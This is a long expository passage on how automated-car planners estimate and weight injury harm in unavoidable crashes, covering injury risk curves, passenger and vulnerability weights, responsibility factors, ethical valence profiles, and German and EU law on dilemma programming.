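The coefficient c₀ sets how violent a crash must be for serious injury to become likely, c₁ sets how quickly the probability then rises, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They used data from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to American police. They treated the left and right sides of a vehicle alike so that the data would not bias the planner against front-seat passengers.

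They print the curve without its coefficients, but Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, publish a full set based on 202 crashes. Their curve uses impact speed instead of delta-v, which makes little difference when the car is more than 20 times as heavy as the person. For a pedestrian of average age, with the term for sex also at its average, the probability of an MAIS3+ injury is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where

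z = −0.460 + 0.091·s + 0.039·h + 0.002·s·h

In this formula, s is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, and h is the height of the front edge of the hood minus 85.25 cm. Those two figures are the averages in the sample. A typical passenger car has a hood edge 75 cm high, so for an impact at 31.7 km/h, s is −11.1, h is −10.25 and z is −1.64. That gives a probability of 16%. Their formulas for other injury levels, and for a car that does not brake at all, complete this table:

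| Injury to the pedestrian | Impact at 32 km/h | Impact at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS2+ ("moderate" or worse) | 38% | 70% |
| MAIS3+ ("serious" or worse) | 16% | 41% |
| Death | 0.6% | 5% |

Braking cuts the chance of serious injury in this collision from 41% to 16%, even though it does not prevent the impact. A planner that used only collision probability would not count this benefit. *Will it stop?* (2026), which assesses automatic emergency braking, multiplies the chance that the braking fails by the chance of injury at the car's original speed, and describes the result as an indication of what could happen. That method would overstate the harm in a crash like this one, where braking slows the car but does not stop it in time.

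A 16% chance is not negligible either. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) cites American data in which about 32% of severe pedestrian injuries happened at impact speeds below 32 km/h.

Researchers often summarise an injury curve by the speed at which the risk of an MAIS3+ injury reaches 10%. Monfort and Mueller put this speed at 24 km/h for American pedestrians. In *Safe speeds*, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) fitted curves to German crashes. Their employer Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, gives 25 km/h for pedestrians and 20 to 25 km/h for collisions between cars and cyclists or motorcyclists. The similar pedestrian figures are reassuring because the data come from different countries.

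Logistic curves are less reliable at the extremes. They never reach zero, and the formula above gives a 2% chance of serious injury at an impact speed of 0 km/h, although the slowest crash in the data was at 5 km/h. A planner that used such a curve for its own passengers could count a jolt they barely noticed as harm. At the high end, *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) warns that in a set of American curves for car occupants, the curve for injuries of any severity is too low above a delta-v of 85 km/h to be consistent with the curves for more severe injuries. The planner's designers should therefore set harm to zero below some small delta-v and check that the curves never cross.

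### The vulnerability constant

Evans and colleagues use a simpler formula, in which harm is delta-v multiplied by a vulnerability constant:

harm = c × Δv, where c = 1 ÷ (1 − P)

P is the probability of an MAIS3+ injury. Under the assumption that hitting a pedestrian does not slow the car, the pedestrian in the example has a delta-v of 8.8 m/s and the people in the car have a delta-v of zero. With P at 16%, the constant is 1.19 and the pedestrian's harm is 10.5. The harm value is not a probability and has no upper limit. The constant is 1.1 when P is 10%, 2 when P is 50% and 100 when P is 99%.

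They chose a straight-line formula because open crash databases lacked the impact speeds needed to fit a proper curve, and they call the method imperfect. Their own example shows the drawback of this simplification. A pedestrian hit at 14.1 m/s has a harm of 15.7, and a passenger whose car hits a wall at 14.2 m/s has a harm of 15.8. Dividing harm by delta-v gives about 1.11 for both, which corresponds to a P of 10%. But 10% is the usual threshold for calling a crash severe, not the chance of injury at 14 m/s. Monfort and Mueller's formula puts the pedestrian's chance of injury at 43%, which would raise the harm to about 25.

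It is less clear how far the passenger's harm should rise, because the sources disagree about car occupants. Evans and colleagues use a threshold of 28 km/h delta-v for a 10% risk in a frontal crash. Autoliv gives a safe speed limit of 55 km/h for cars that may meet head-on, and two equally heavy cars that collided at that speed would each have a delta-v of 55 km/h, about twice as much. If Autoliv is right, the passenger who hits the wall at 51 km/h has a risk just under 10%, and the near-tie with the pedestrian disappears.

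Pickering and Burnham estimate harm to occupants from how far the front of the car crumples, rather than from delta-v, and treat anything under 59 cm as low risk because the damage stays out of the passenger compartment. For pedestrians, they use impact speed. They need a conversion to put centimetres of crumpling and metres per second on one scale, and that conversion determines how many pedestrians' injuries equal one passenger's.

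### Where to draw the line

MAIS3+ counts only injuries of grade 3 or higher, and this cutoff is partly arbitrary. A simple break of the thigh bone is usually grade 3 and counts, while a broken shin is usually grade 2 and does not, even if it leaves someone with a permanent limp. The grades mainly reflect the threat to life rather than lasting effects. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that there is no common definition of a life-changing injury, and that most studies use a 10% risk of an MAIS3+ injury instead.

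Geisslinger and colleagues decline to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. That is understandable, but if a scale counts every MAIS3+ injury once, the software still treats death, paralysis and a broken thigh as equally bad.

The table above shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian at 50 km/h or three at 32 km/h. On the MAIS3+ scale, the total harm is 0.41 for the one and 0.49 for the three, so the planner hits the one. On a scale that counts only deaths, the total is about 0.05 for the one and 0.02 for the three, so the planner hits the three. The choice changes because the risk of death rises much faster with speed than the risk of serious injury. The exact rise is uncertain, but *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites a study of 2,127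 crashes in which the risk of death rose more than fivefold between 30 and 50 km/h. Even a fivefold rise would reverse the choice.

*EPSM* (2025), a metric for testing how well a car perceives its surroundings, puts death at the top of a severity scale from 0 to 1. A crash scores at least 0.8 if the chance of death is 50% or more, and between 0.4 and 0.8 if only the combined chance of death or serious injury is that high. All other crashes score below 0.4, which the paper describes as harmless to vulnerable road users. If serious injury means MAIS3+, the pedestrian crash at 32 km/h scores 0.13, and the one at 50 km/h also falls in the harmless range, despite a 41% chance of serious injury. Scores still rise within that range, but calling it harmless is misleading.

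A designer could avoid a single cut-off by combining several curves and weighting each level of injury separately. The designer would then have to state openly how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and would probably be asked to defend the answer.

### Fixed penalties and the Google patent

Some systems assign a fixed penalty to each kind of event instead of modeling injuries. The Google patent that Goodall discusses does this for the car stuck behind a truck. Besides crashes, its table lists losing the camera's current view, which has a magnitude of 10, compared with 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. Hitting one pedestrian therefore counts as much as losing the view 10,000 times. The two events carry the same risk because losing the view is far more likely, at 10%.

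Putting different events on one scale lets a planner weigh a better view against a small danger to people. But this scale assigns the same magnitude of harm to hitting a pedestrian at any speed, so slowing from 50 to 32 km/h before an unavoidable impact does not reduce the calculated harm.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) combines the two approaches. It trains a planner by trial and error in simulation. The planner gains 25 points for reaching the destination, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or driving off the road. Li and Okhrin then add a separate cost based on Geisslinger's harm equations. In 75 test scenarios, the average risk to other road users was 0.40 with the fixed penalties alone and 0.07 in the best version with the added cost. The comparison favours the new version, because Li and Okhrin measured risk with the same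 equations they had used in training and also changed the training method.

### Property and money

Geisslinger and colleagues exclude property damage from harm, and Evans and colleagues assign a wall zero harm, whatever its historical or sentimental value. This prevents a planner from weighing an injury against damage to an expensive car. But it also gives the planner no reason to hit a hedge rather than a parked car when neither collision would hurt anyone, so property damage needs a separate cost.

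The simplest rule is to consider property damage only when two trajectories have equal harm. But harms calculated to many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so a planner that followed the rule literally would wreck a parked car to spare the vehicle's passenger a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. The designer can treat very small differences in harm as ties, but must then decide how much added risk of injury is acceptable to avoid property damage.

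Another approach is to set such prices openly. Goodall cites two figures that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for each hour of travel time saved per person. At those prices, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 707,000 hours of travel time, or 81 years. Delaying one passenger by a minute costs 22 cents, so slowing down enough to cause that delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a death by more than about one in 42 million. Using money also makes it possible to compare deaths with injuries and property damage.

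Goodall warns against using these prices when death is nearly certain. The $9.4 million is what a government should be willing to spend to prevent one death among many people who each face a small risk. It does not entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that sum, and most people would not consult it before deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. A pedestrian directly in front of a car that can't stop is in much the same position. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, because a constant value would make one certain death equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand risk for each of a thousand people.

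### How the estimates go wrong

If an error doubles everyone's estimated harm, the same trajectory still has the lowest total, although more trajectories will exceed the maximum acceptable risk. Errors that affect one person's estimate more than another's are worse, because they can change whom the car hits.

Crash databases miss many minor crashes. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at low speed and seriously injure ten of them. If 40 of the other crashes go unreported, the data show ten serious injuries in 60 crashes, and the risk looks like 17% instead of 10%. Such gaps are probably largest at low speeds, where more people walk away, so the curve will understate the benefit of slowing down. Monfort and Mueller's crash files contained too many severe cases, so they weighted the crashes to match national figures. Those figures also come largely from police reports, in which officers grade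 injuries on a simpler scale called KABCO. A statistical conversion then turns the grades into MAIS. Geisslinger's data come from the same national sample and have the same gaps.

The car may also misclassify a road user. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian should matter little. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) uses nearly the same coefficient for collision speed in its injury models for cyclists (0.032) and pedestrians (0.033). Mistaking a person for an object is far worse, because it sets their harm to zero. If the software assigns a shape a 60% chance of being a cardboard box and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, it should multiply the pedestrian's harm of 0.16 by 0.4 instead of treating the shape as a box. The result, about 0.06, may be enough to make the car choose another path.

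The planner seldom knows how many people are in another vehicle. It may be empty, as many robotaxis are, or a full minibus. If each occupant has a 5% chance of serious injury, the vehicle's total harm is 0.05 with one person on board and 0.20 with four. Injury curves also describe one person at a time. To combine people in two vehicles, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates the chance that at least one of them is injured, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. If each has a 50% chance of injury, the result is 75%. This is a sensible measure of how often crashes injure somebody, but it counts a crash that injures both people the same as one that injures only one of them.

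Evans and colleagues add that the car cannot know how occupants are sitting or how strong the other vehicle's structure is. Their thresholds come from crashes without a rollover and cover belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, so they may be too high for an elderly passenger or an unbelted one. The point of impact also matters. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) uses German data to estimate that the risk of severe or fatal injury in a car struck at 60 km/h is about 30% if the impact is at the driver's cabin and below 20% if it is at the front or back. A small error in predicting where the other car will be can therefore raise that risk by half.

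A pedestrian's risk of injury depends heavily on the vehicle's shape. Monfort and Mueller estimate that at 56 km/h, the chance of an MAIS3+ injury is 52% with a car of typical height and about 90% with a typical pickup truck. A manufacturer knows its vehicle's height and can include it in the risk estimate, but the age and height of the person ahead are harder to account for. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because a hood that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's chest, so their curve does not cover the children whom a school-zone planner has to consider. *Understanding the Role of Covariates* also reports that steering during the impact can increase the sideways force on the head.

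Delta-v describes only the first impact. A pedestrian may then hit the ground, and a tall vehicle is more likely to throw the person forward and run them over. A curve fitted to real crashes includes the average effect of these later impacts, but it does not account for what is around the car at the time. In the fatal Tempe crash, the motorcyclist fell into the next lane. A planner that estimated harm from the first collision alone would probably have predicted a much milder injury.

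## Deciding whose harm counts, and for how much

Once a planner has an expected harm for each person near the car, it can count everyone's harm equally or multiply each person's harm by a weight. A weight of 2 makes the harm count double, and 0.5 makes it count half. Designers and ethicists have proposed unequal weights based on whether a person is easily hurt, is the car's own passenger, caused the danger or had nothing to do with it, or is a child. Some of these grounds are much better justified than others, and the law excludes a few of them.

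### Vulnerability

A planner that weights everyone's harm equally already favours pedestrians. A pedestrian hit by a car at 32 km/h has roughly a 16% chance of serious injury, while the people in the car have almost none, so the planner will avoid her if it can to minimise total expected harm. Giving her harm extra weight counts her fragility twice. With a weight of 2, the 16% risk from hitting her counts as 32%, so the planner would instead choose a manoeuvre that gives a driver a 30% chance of serious injury, nearly doubling the expected harm.

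Geisslinger and colleagues give a reason for giving extra weight to harm to pedestrians and cyclists that does not depend on their fragility. They are light and slow, so they bring little danger into traffic, and without motor vehicles there would be hardly any road deaths. This resembles strict liability, the legal principle that people who do something dangerous are liable for the damage even if they were not careless. The planner therefore assigns every motorised road user a small share of responsibility, based on mass, which lowers the weight of that road user's risk. This is reasonable for a driver alone in a heavy pickup truck, but less so for a bus, because the passengers control nothing and the bus is heavy only because it carries so many of them.

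Equal protection is another possible reason to do more than minimise total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group wants vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as everyone else. In the researchers' simulations, pedestrians and cyclists faced higher risks than other people even when the planner tried to distribute risk fairly.

Accounting for vulnerability can also create bad incentives. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and a helmet lowers one rider's harm from 0.5 to 0.3. A planner that minimises harm will hit the rider with the helmet. Evans and colleagues, who take the example from Goodall, note that this discourages helmets and so makes the roads more dangerous overall. Deliberately hitting the other rider would look like punishment for breaking the law. They suggest it might be wise to ignore helmets, even though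 a helmet clearly affects the rider's injuries. The same argument applies to seat belts and cars with good crash ratings. A designer could let the planner distinguish pedestrians from car occupants but ignore any protection that individuals have bought or put on.

### The car's own passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described a "social dilemma" in 2016. People in their surveys approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that this gives manufacturers an incentive to build planners that favor their own passengers, which could leave weaker road users with more of the risk.

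The effect of favouring passengers depends on how strongly the planner favours them. Take again the car whose four remaining trajectories hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. Suppose its planner changes the weight on harm to its passengers and leaves the weight on harm to everyone else at 1.

| Weight on the passengers' harm | The car heads for |
|---|---|
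| Below about 0.7 | The wall |
| About 0.7 to 6.9 | The oncoming vehicle |
| Above about 6.9 | The pedestrian |

In this example, the planner could give harm to its passengers six times the weight of harm to other people and still choose the same manoeuvre. But when two options are nearly equal, a passenger weight of 1.1 can decide who gets hit, and over a large fleet even a slight preference for passengers would move some injuries from them to other people.

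Evans and colleagues think that some partiality is morally admirable. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and a car that never gave any priority to her or her children might seem villainous to her, even if it treated everyone impartially. If automated cars are safer than human drivers but nobody will ride in one that might sacrifice them, making the cars impartial could also lead to more deaths by delaying their adoption.

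People outside the car have a strong argument against favoring passengers, because they benefit less from the trip and nobody asked them whether they would accept extra risk. Favoring passengers is also partly self-defeating. A woman who rides to work and walks to lunch is safer during her commute but faces more risk at midday, when she has no vehicle around her.

Passengers may not gain much from a selfish planner, meaning one that minimises only its own car's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios: a selfish one, one that ignored risk, and their own design, which tried to distribute risk fairly. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar with the selfish and fair planners, but everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks with the fair one. There were few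 simulated crashes, and they only partly support this result, because the selfish and fair planners did about the same total harm to people outside the car.

Another approach is to let passengers decide. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that passengers could set anywhere between sacrificing themselves for others and protecting themselves at others' expense. The best argument for it comes from an example by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister. A car on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and a human driver could choose to go over the cliff to spare them. If the software decides instead, the driver loses that choice, even if the software's decision is morally correct. The commission worried that people would then no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death.

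A knob would give passengers back the choice, but it would also let them choose to endanger the children. German criminal law can excuse a driver who kills somebody in an emergency to save his own life, because he acted under pressure. A passenger who sets a knob in his driveway is under no such pressure. Kirchmair argues on similar grounds that neither companies nor private individuals may settle these questions. A knob that let passengers lower their own weight below 1 but not raise it would avoid most of the objection, although a parent's generous setting would still apply to the children in the back seat.

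Kirchmair cites a Mercedes representative who reportedly said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of pedestrians. Germany responded with the "Mercedes rule" in a 2022 decree. When a car can keep its occupants out of mortal danger only by endangering other people's lives, the rule forbids it to rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. A weight above 1 for the occupants would break the rule in such cases. The rule concerns danger to life, so it does not clearly prohibit a slight preference for occupants when the worst likely outcome is a bruise.

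### Responsibility for the danger

Few people would object if a car gave somewhat less weight to a driver who had just run a red light than to the cyclist he was about to hit. Geisslinger and colleagues formalize this intuition by assigning each road user a responsibility factor, r. When the planner adds up everyone's risk, it multiplies each person's risk by 1 − r. A factor of 0 leaves the risk unchanged and a factor of 0.5 halves it. They exclude a factor of 1 because it would give that person's risk no weight. The discount applies only to the total, so the parts of the cost function that concern the spread of risk and the worst possible injury still count the responsible person in full.

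Their printed formula needs a small correction to work this way. It divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the discount. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.25, and subtracting a factor of 0.5 would make it −0.25, so the formula would favor endangering that person. Dividing the discount by four as well leaves a weight of 0.125, half the usual weight, which is evidently what they intend.

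The planner calculates responsibility from reachable sets, the areas each road user could physically and legally reach by a given moment. A person is not responsible under the traffic rules for a possible collision inside her set, but if the collision lies outside it, either it cannot happen or she has broken a rule. The planner also uses these sets to compare what each party could still do to avoid the collision, which usually makes the rear driver responsible for a rear-end crash. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how large the factor should be for each kind of violation.

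Suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red light. Braking leaves her with an expected harm of 0.30, and swerving would spare her but give a law-abiding cyclist an expected harm of 0.20. If the car weights both harms equally, it swerves. If it multiplies the pedestrian's harm by a factor of 0.5 because she broke the law, her harm counts as 0.15 and the car brakes in its lane. The decision changes when the factor falls below two thirds.

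Fairness is the main argument for the factor, since people who follow the rules should be able to rely on others doing so. Geisslinger and colleagues add that it may deter pedestrians from relying on automated cars to stop and stepping in front of them. That effect is doubtful, because someone who steps out expects the car to stop, and the factor matters only when the car can't spare everyone. The 2,000 scenarios provide no evidence either way, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of the test.

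Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Kauppinen in support of taking responsibility into account, but they also cite his point that responsibility can be complex to determine. A pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one running for his life, though both make the same movement. Geisslinger and colleagues think a planner has to work with the limited information it can get, and that people should start even if their solutions are imperfect. But a planner that cannot tell the two pedestrians apart could also set the responsibility factor to 0 for both.

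Two Waymo collisions show how the calculation could go wrong. In Dallas, a pedestrian was thrown into the car's path and landed somewhere they could not lawfully have reached on foot, so a simple version of the test would assign them responsibility. In Santa Monica, a nine-year-old crossed away from the crosswalk, so her harm might also have counted for less. German civil law does not hold children under ten liable for accidents of this kind. A planner could exempt them too, but it would first have to estimate people's ages, which creates another problem. The software's rules may also be incomplete. Pek and Althoff's verification software sometimes intervened without good reason because it lacked certain right-of-way rules, and a planner with the same gap would assign fault to drivers who had done nothing wrong.

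The consequences can also be out of proportion to the offence. Crossing on red usually carries a small fine, but with a factor of 0.5 it could decide who dies. A small factor avoids most of these problems. At 0.1, responsibility changes the decision only if the two expected harms are within 10% of each other, and a tie-breaker would be useful in those cases anyway.

### People who are not involved

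A person on the pavement may have no connection with the danger. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving protects such people with a prohibition instead of assigning a weight to their harm. Under its ninth rule, people who take part in creating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues propose a similar restriction for one of their decision rules, such as a complete ban on using the pavement. They reason that uninvolved people may not know about the danger and may never have agreed to take part in it.

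If harm to the person on the pavement is given a weight of 10, or even a much larger one, enough harm on the road will still outweigh it. A prohibition on harming her would apply however much harm on the road could be avoided by breaking it. Most people accept such limits elsewhere. They think a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients, or even fifty.

The difficulty is deciding who is involved. An oncoming driver helps to create the risks of traffic by taking part in it, but may have had nothing to do with the emergency. The commission's wording suggests that this driver is involved, but Evans and colleagues look at the interaction that produced the dilemma, which suggests that the driver is not.

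A complete ban can also increase the expected harm. Suppose a car will hit a child, with a harm of 0.4, unless it mounts a pavement that looks empty but has a 1% chance of containing an undetected person. Even if that person would suffer the worst possible injury, the expected harm on the pavement is only 0.01, yet under the ban the car must hit the child. In the example with four trajectories, steering for the wall carries a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian, so a designer would have to decide whether the ban covers that option too. A limit on the probability of hitting an uninvolved person would keep most of the ban's protection. The limit should be low, because the car's estimate is most likely to miss people its sensors have not detected.

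### Ethical valences and moral profiles

Evans and colleagues combine several of these grounds in their Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more badly that person would be hurt. Each person also has an ethical valence, which reflects how acceptable society finds it to satisfy their claim. A procedure called a moral profile combines the claim and the valence.

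In the 2020 paper, valences are ranks. The paper gives this example, based on surveys in which people in Western countries preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable:

| Rank | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian up to 18 |
| B | Pedestrian of 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger up to 18 |
| D | Vehicle passenger of 65 or over |
| E | Pedestrian between 18 and 65 |
| F | Vehicle passenger between 18 and 65 |

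Now suppose that an automated car with one young and two adult passengers can hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car with one young and one elderly occupant, or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the oncoming car second and the automated car third. With the profile that Evans and colleagues call risk-averse altruism, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It discards every manoeuvre in which the collision would be severe for its own passengers. A collision counts as severe if its speed difference exceeds a set limit, for example 7.8 m/s for a frontal impact.
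2. From the rest, it picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm to the road user with the highest valence.
3. If two manoeuvres tie, it picks the one that is better for its passengers.
4. If step 1 leaves nothing, it minimises the expected harm to its passengers.

The figures below are for 27 km/h. Harm here is delta-v multiplied by the vulnerability constant, so it can exceed 1. Each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 20% chance of ending in a neighbouring outcome, so the pedestrian is at some risk in every row.

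| The car heads for | Speed difference | Severe? | Expected harm to passengers | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 14.9 m/s | Yes | 4.08 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian | 5.6 m/s | No | 1.12 | 4.51 |
| Wall | 6.1 m/s | No | 4.86 | 0.56 |

Step 1 rules out the oncoming car. Of the two remaining options, the wall is much better for the pedestrian, so the altruistic car drives into the wall.

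At 54 km/h, the same profile does the opposite. All three collisions are now severe, so the planner goes to step 4 and protects its passengers. Their expected harm is 12.64 at the wall, 7.02 with the oncoming car and 2.46 with the pedestrian, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian. The rival profile, threshold egoism, protects the passengers unless doing so would mean a severe collision for someone with a higher valence. It hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h and the wall at 54 km/h, so at the higher speed it exposes its passengers to more expected harm than the altruistic profile does.

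Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching from one party's harm to the other's may seem extreme, and that many compromises are possible. The example shows that a compromise would be better, because these profiles count only one party's harm at a time, and so the pedestrian's claim stops affecting the decision just when her injuries would be worst. A buyer who chose a car for its altruism would also be surprised by how it behaves above a certain speed.

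In the 2023 chapter, valences can be numbers. One version multiplies each person's expected harm by their valence. Another minimises the largest expected harm, taking valences into account, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. If the car cannot get people's expected harm below the threshold, the valences determine who has the strongest claim to protection. When valences are multipliers, they influence every decision, so their exact size matters a great deal. Evans and colleagues suggest setting them by agreeing on the right result in a number of standard cases, then looking for valences that produce those results.

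### Should age or sex count?

Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways a person's age can enter the calculation. Older people are more likely to be badly hurt in the same collision, so age can affect the estimate of harm. It can also affect the valence, if a society prefers to protect children or to honour the old. These can conflict, since counting frailty favours protecting a man of 80 over a man of 30, while counting the years each has left to live favours the younger man. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and sex out of their harm model and accept that this makes the estimate less accurate.

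The case for favouring children is the strongest. They understand traffic poorly and did not choose to be near it. A rule that protects children also treats people equally over a whole lifetime, since every adult was once a child and would have had the same protection. A rule that favours women or men lacks this defence, because most people would benefit from it either all their lives or never.

Evans and colleagues insist that a valence is meant to bring in morally relevant factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not to measure popularity. But they also list gender among the possible criteria without explaining how it could be morally relevant. Their own example of discrimination is a coffee machine that in effect applies a valence based on age and sex. If a survey found that people preferred to spare one sex, that would be evidence of prejudice and would not justify programming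 the preference into vehicles.

Even for children, ranks like those in the table are hard to defend. The table puts a 17-year-old pedestrian in the top group and a 19-year-old pedestrian below a pensioner in a car, but no camera can reliably tell those ages apart. A car can protect children without giving them a higher weight, by using apparent age only to predict movement. A small child at the kerb is more likely to run out, which is a good reason to slow down early, and slowing down makes the car safer for everyone.

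### What German law allows

The German commission's rules on unavoidable harm influenced most of what followed. They were recommendations and had no legal force. Four of them bear directly on weights:

- Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, with cars that drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible (rule 5).
- Human life has the highest priority, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people (rule 7).
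- Nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question (rule 8).
- Distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution are forbidden, and so is offsetting victims against one another. Programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable" (rule 9).

The commission knew that even the priority of people over property has exceptions. Hitting a road tanker may cause an oil spill, and damaging a power installation may cut off a city's electricity, either of which could hurt more people than the original collision. It kept the simple rule because a car could follow it, but could not follow one that required it to foresee such consequences.

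In 2021 parliament turned part of this into law. With the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the new law, the federal government wanted to move driverless vehicles from testing to regular operation. Section 1e(2) of the amended Road Traffic Act requires such a vehicle to have a *System der Unfallvermeidung*, an accident-avoidance system. In substance, the system must meet three conditions:

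1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life or property, it must take their importance into account and put human life first.
3. If it cannot avoid harm to one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

Weights for age and sex are therefore unlawful when lives are at stake. The Act seems to leave room for weights based on vulnerability and responsibility, because walking and having just run a red light are not obviously personal characteristics. It is less clear whether a planner may account for frailty, since the commission's list includes physical constitution, and a harm model that includes age can have the same effect on who gets hit as an explicit weight. The third condition mentions only human life, but a planner that measures harm as the chance of any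 serious injury cannot separate threats to life from other threats, so its designers would be legally safest leaving out personal traits entirely.

### Fewer lives or more

Parliament did not adopt the commission's ban on offsetting victims, or any rule in its place. The Act neither allows nor forbids a car to hit one person in order to spare five. Kirchmair considers this the Act's main failing, because it leaves manufacturers to make a decision that Kirchmair believes private companies have no right to make.

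Kirchmair's argument starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable measures to protect life. Suppose a car that cannot stop is heading for five people and could swerve towards one. Each possible law needs a justification:

- If the state requires the car to swerve, it shares responsibility for the death of the one.
- If it forbids swerving, it lets five people die whom the car could have saved.
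- If it requires a random choice, three people die on average, where swerving would cost one life.

Since every option harms someone, Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group. In this view, the Convention neither requires nor prohibits a rule to do so.

The argument on the other side rests on human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution declares inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. Most German legal scholars conclude that nobody may offset one life against others, however many there are. On this view, the difference in numbers does not entitle the state to choose one person's death over five.

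Kirchmair replies that road traffic is different, because the airliner's passengers would certainly have died and everyone knew who they were, while a programmer compares probabilities for people whom nobody can yet identify. A person who did not know which group she would be in would want the car to spare the larger one. Suppose six people are split into a group of five and a group of one, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. A coin toss between the groups gives each person a one in two chance of dying, and sparing the larger group reduces this to one in six.

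The commission accepted part of this reasoning. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed, and found the programming constitutional if it lowered the risk to every road user "in equal measure". But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It said a different answer might be right when several lives are already in imminent danger, and admitted that its members had not reached agreement.

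The rule lowers everyone's risk "in equal measure" only if everybody is equally likely to be in either group, as the calculation with six people assumes. Someone who always cycles alone is never in the group of five. In such a collision, a coin toss would give her an even chance of survival, while a rule that spares the larger group would mean certain death. Bus passengers gain most from the rule. Most people travel alone on some trips and in company on others, and these collisions are so rare that the solitary cyclist loses very little safety overall. Still, because the benefit is unequal, the rule's supporters have to defend it as fair enough.

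Kirchmair's other arguments are weaker. One is that the law must be able to count lives, because it punishes genocide more severely than a single murder. But more deaths can make a crime worse without making it permissible to kill one person to save five. Kirchmair also cites the siege of a Moscow theatre, where the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a dangerous gas because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. The gas was meant to rescue the same people it endangered, as Kirchmair concedes, whereas a swerve endangers someone other than the people it is meant to save.

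The commission's remark about lives already in danger suggests a compromise. If everyone is already in the car's path, the car may steer to hit as few people as possible, but it may not turn towards someone who was safe. This resembles the rule about uninvolved people and has the same weakness, because it is not always clear who is in the car's path. On a bend, a car that follows the road threatens different people from one that continues in a straight line.

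German lawyers disagree about whether someone who programs cars to swerve towards the smaller group could be guilty of homicide. One side argues that a programmer at a desk can't rely on the excuses that criminal law offers to a person in an emergency. The other replies that programming which lowers everyone's risk beforehand creates no danger that the law disapproves of. The commission compared such systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills somebody, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to prevent it.

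### Rules outside Germany

A 2022 European Union regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, sets similar limits. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The regulation explicitly supports considering road users' vulnerability, which the system's strategy for avoiding or reducing collisions "should" take into account. It also requires the vehicle to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. As Kirchmair notes, one could read this as an instruction to hit the smaller group, but the regulation does not state that.

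When Kirchmair reviewed the law in 2023, the United States had no federal or state rules on dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires driverless cars to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the automated system fails. Neither requirement prevents a manufacturer from weighting harm to a car's passengers seven times as heavily as harm to others, although the company might have to explain that number to a jury.

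## Choosing the rule that combines the harms

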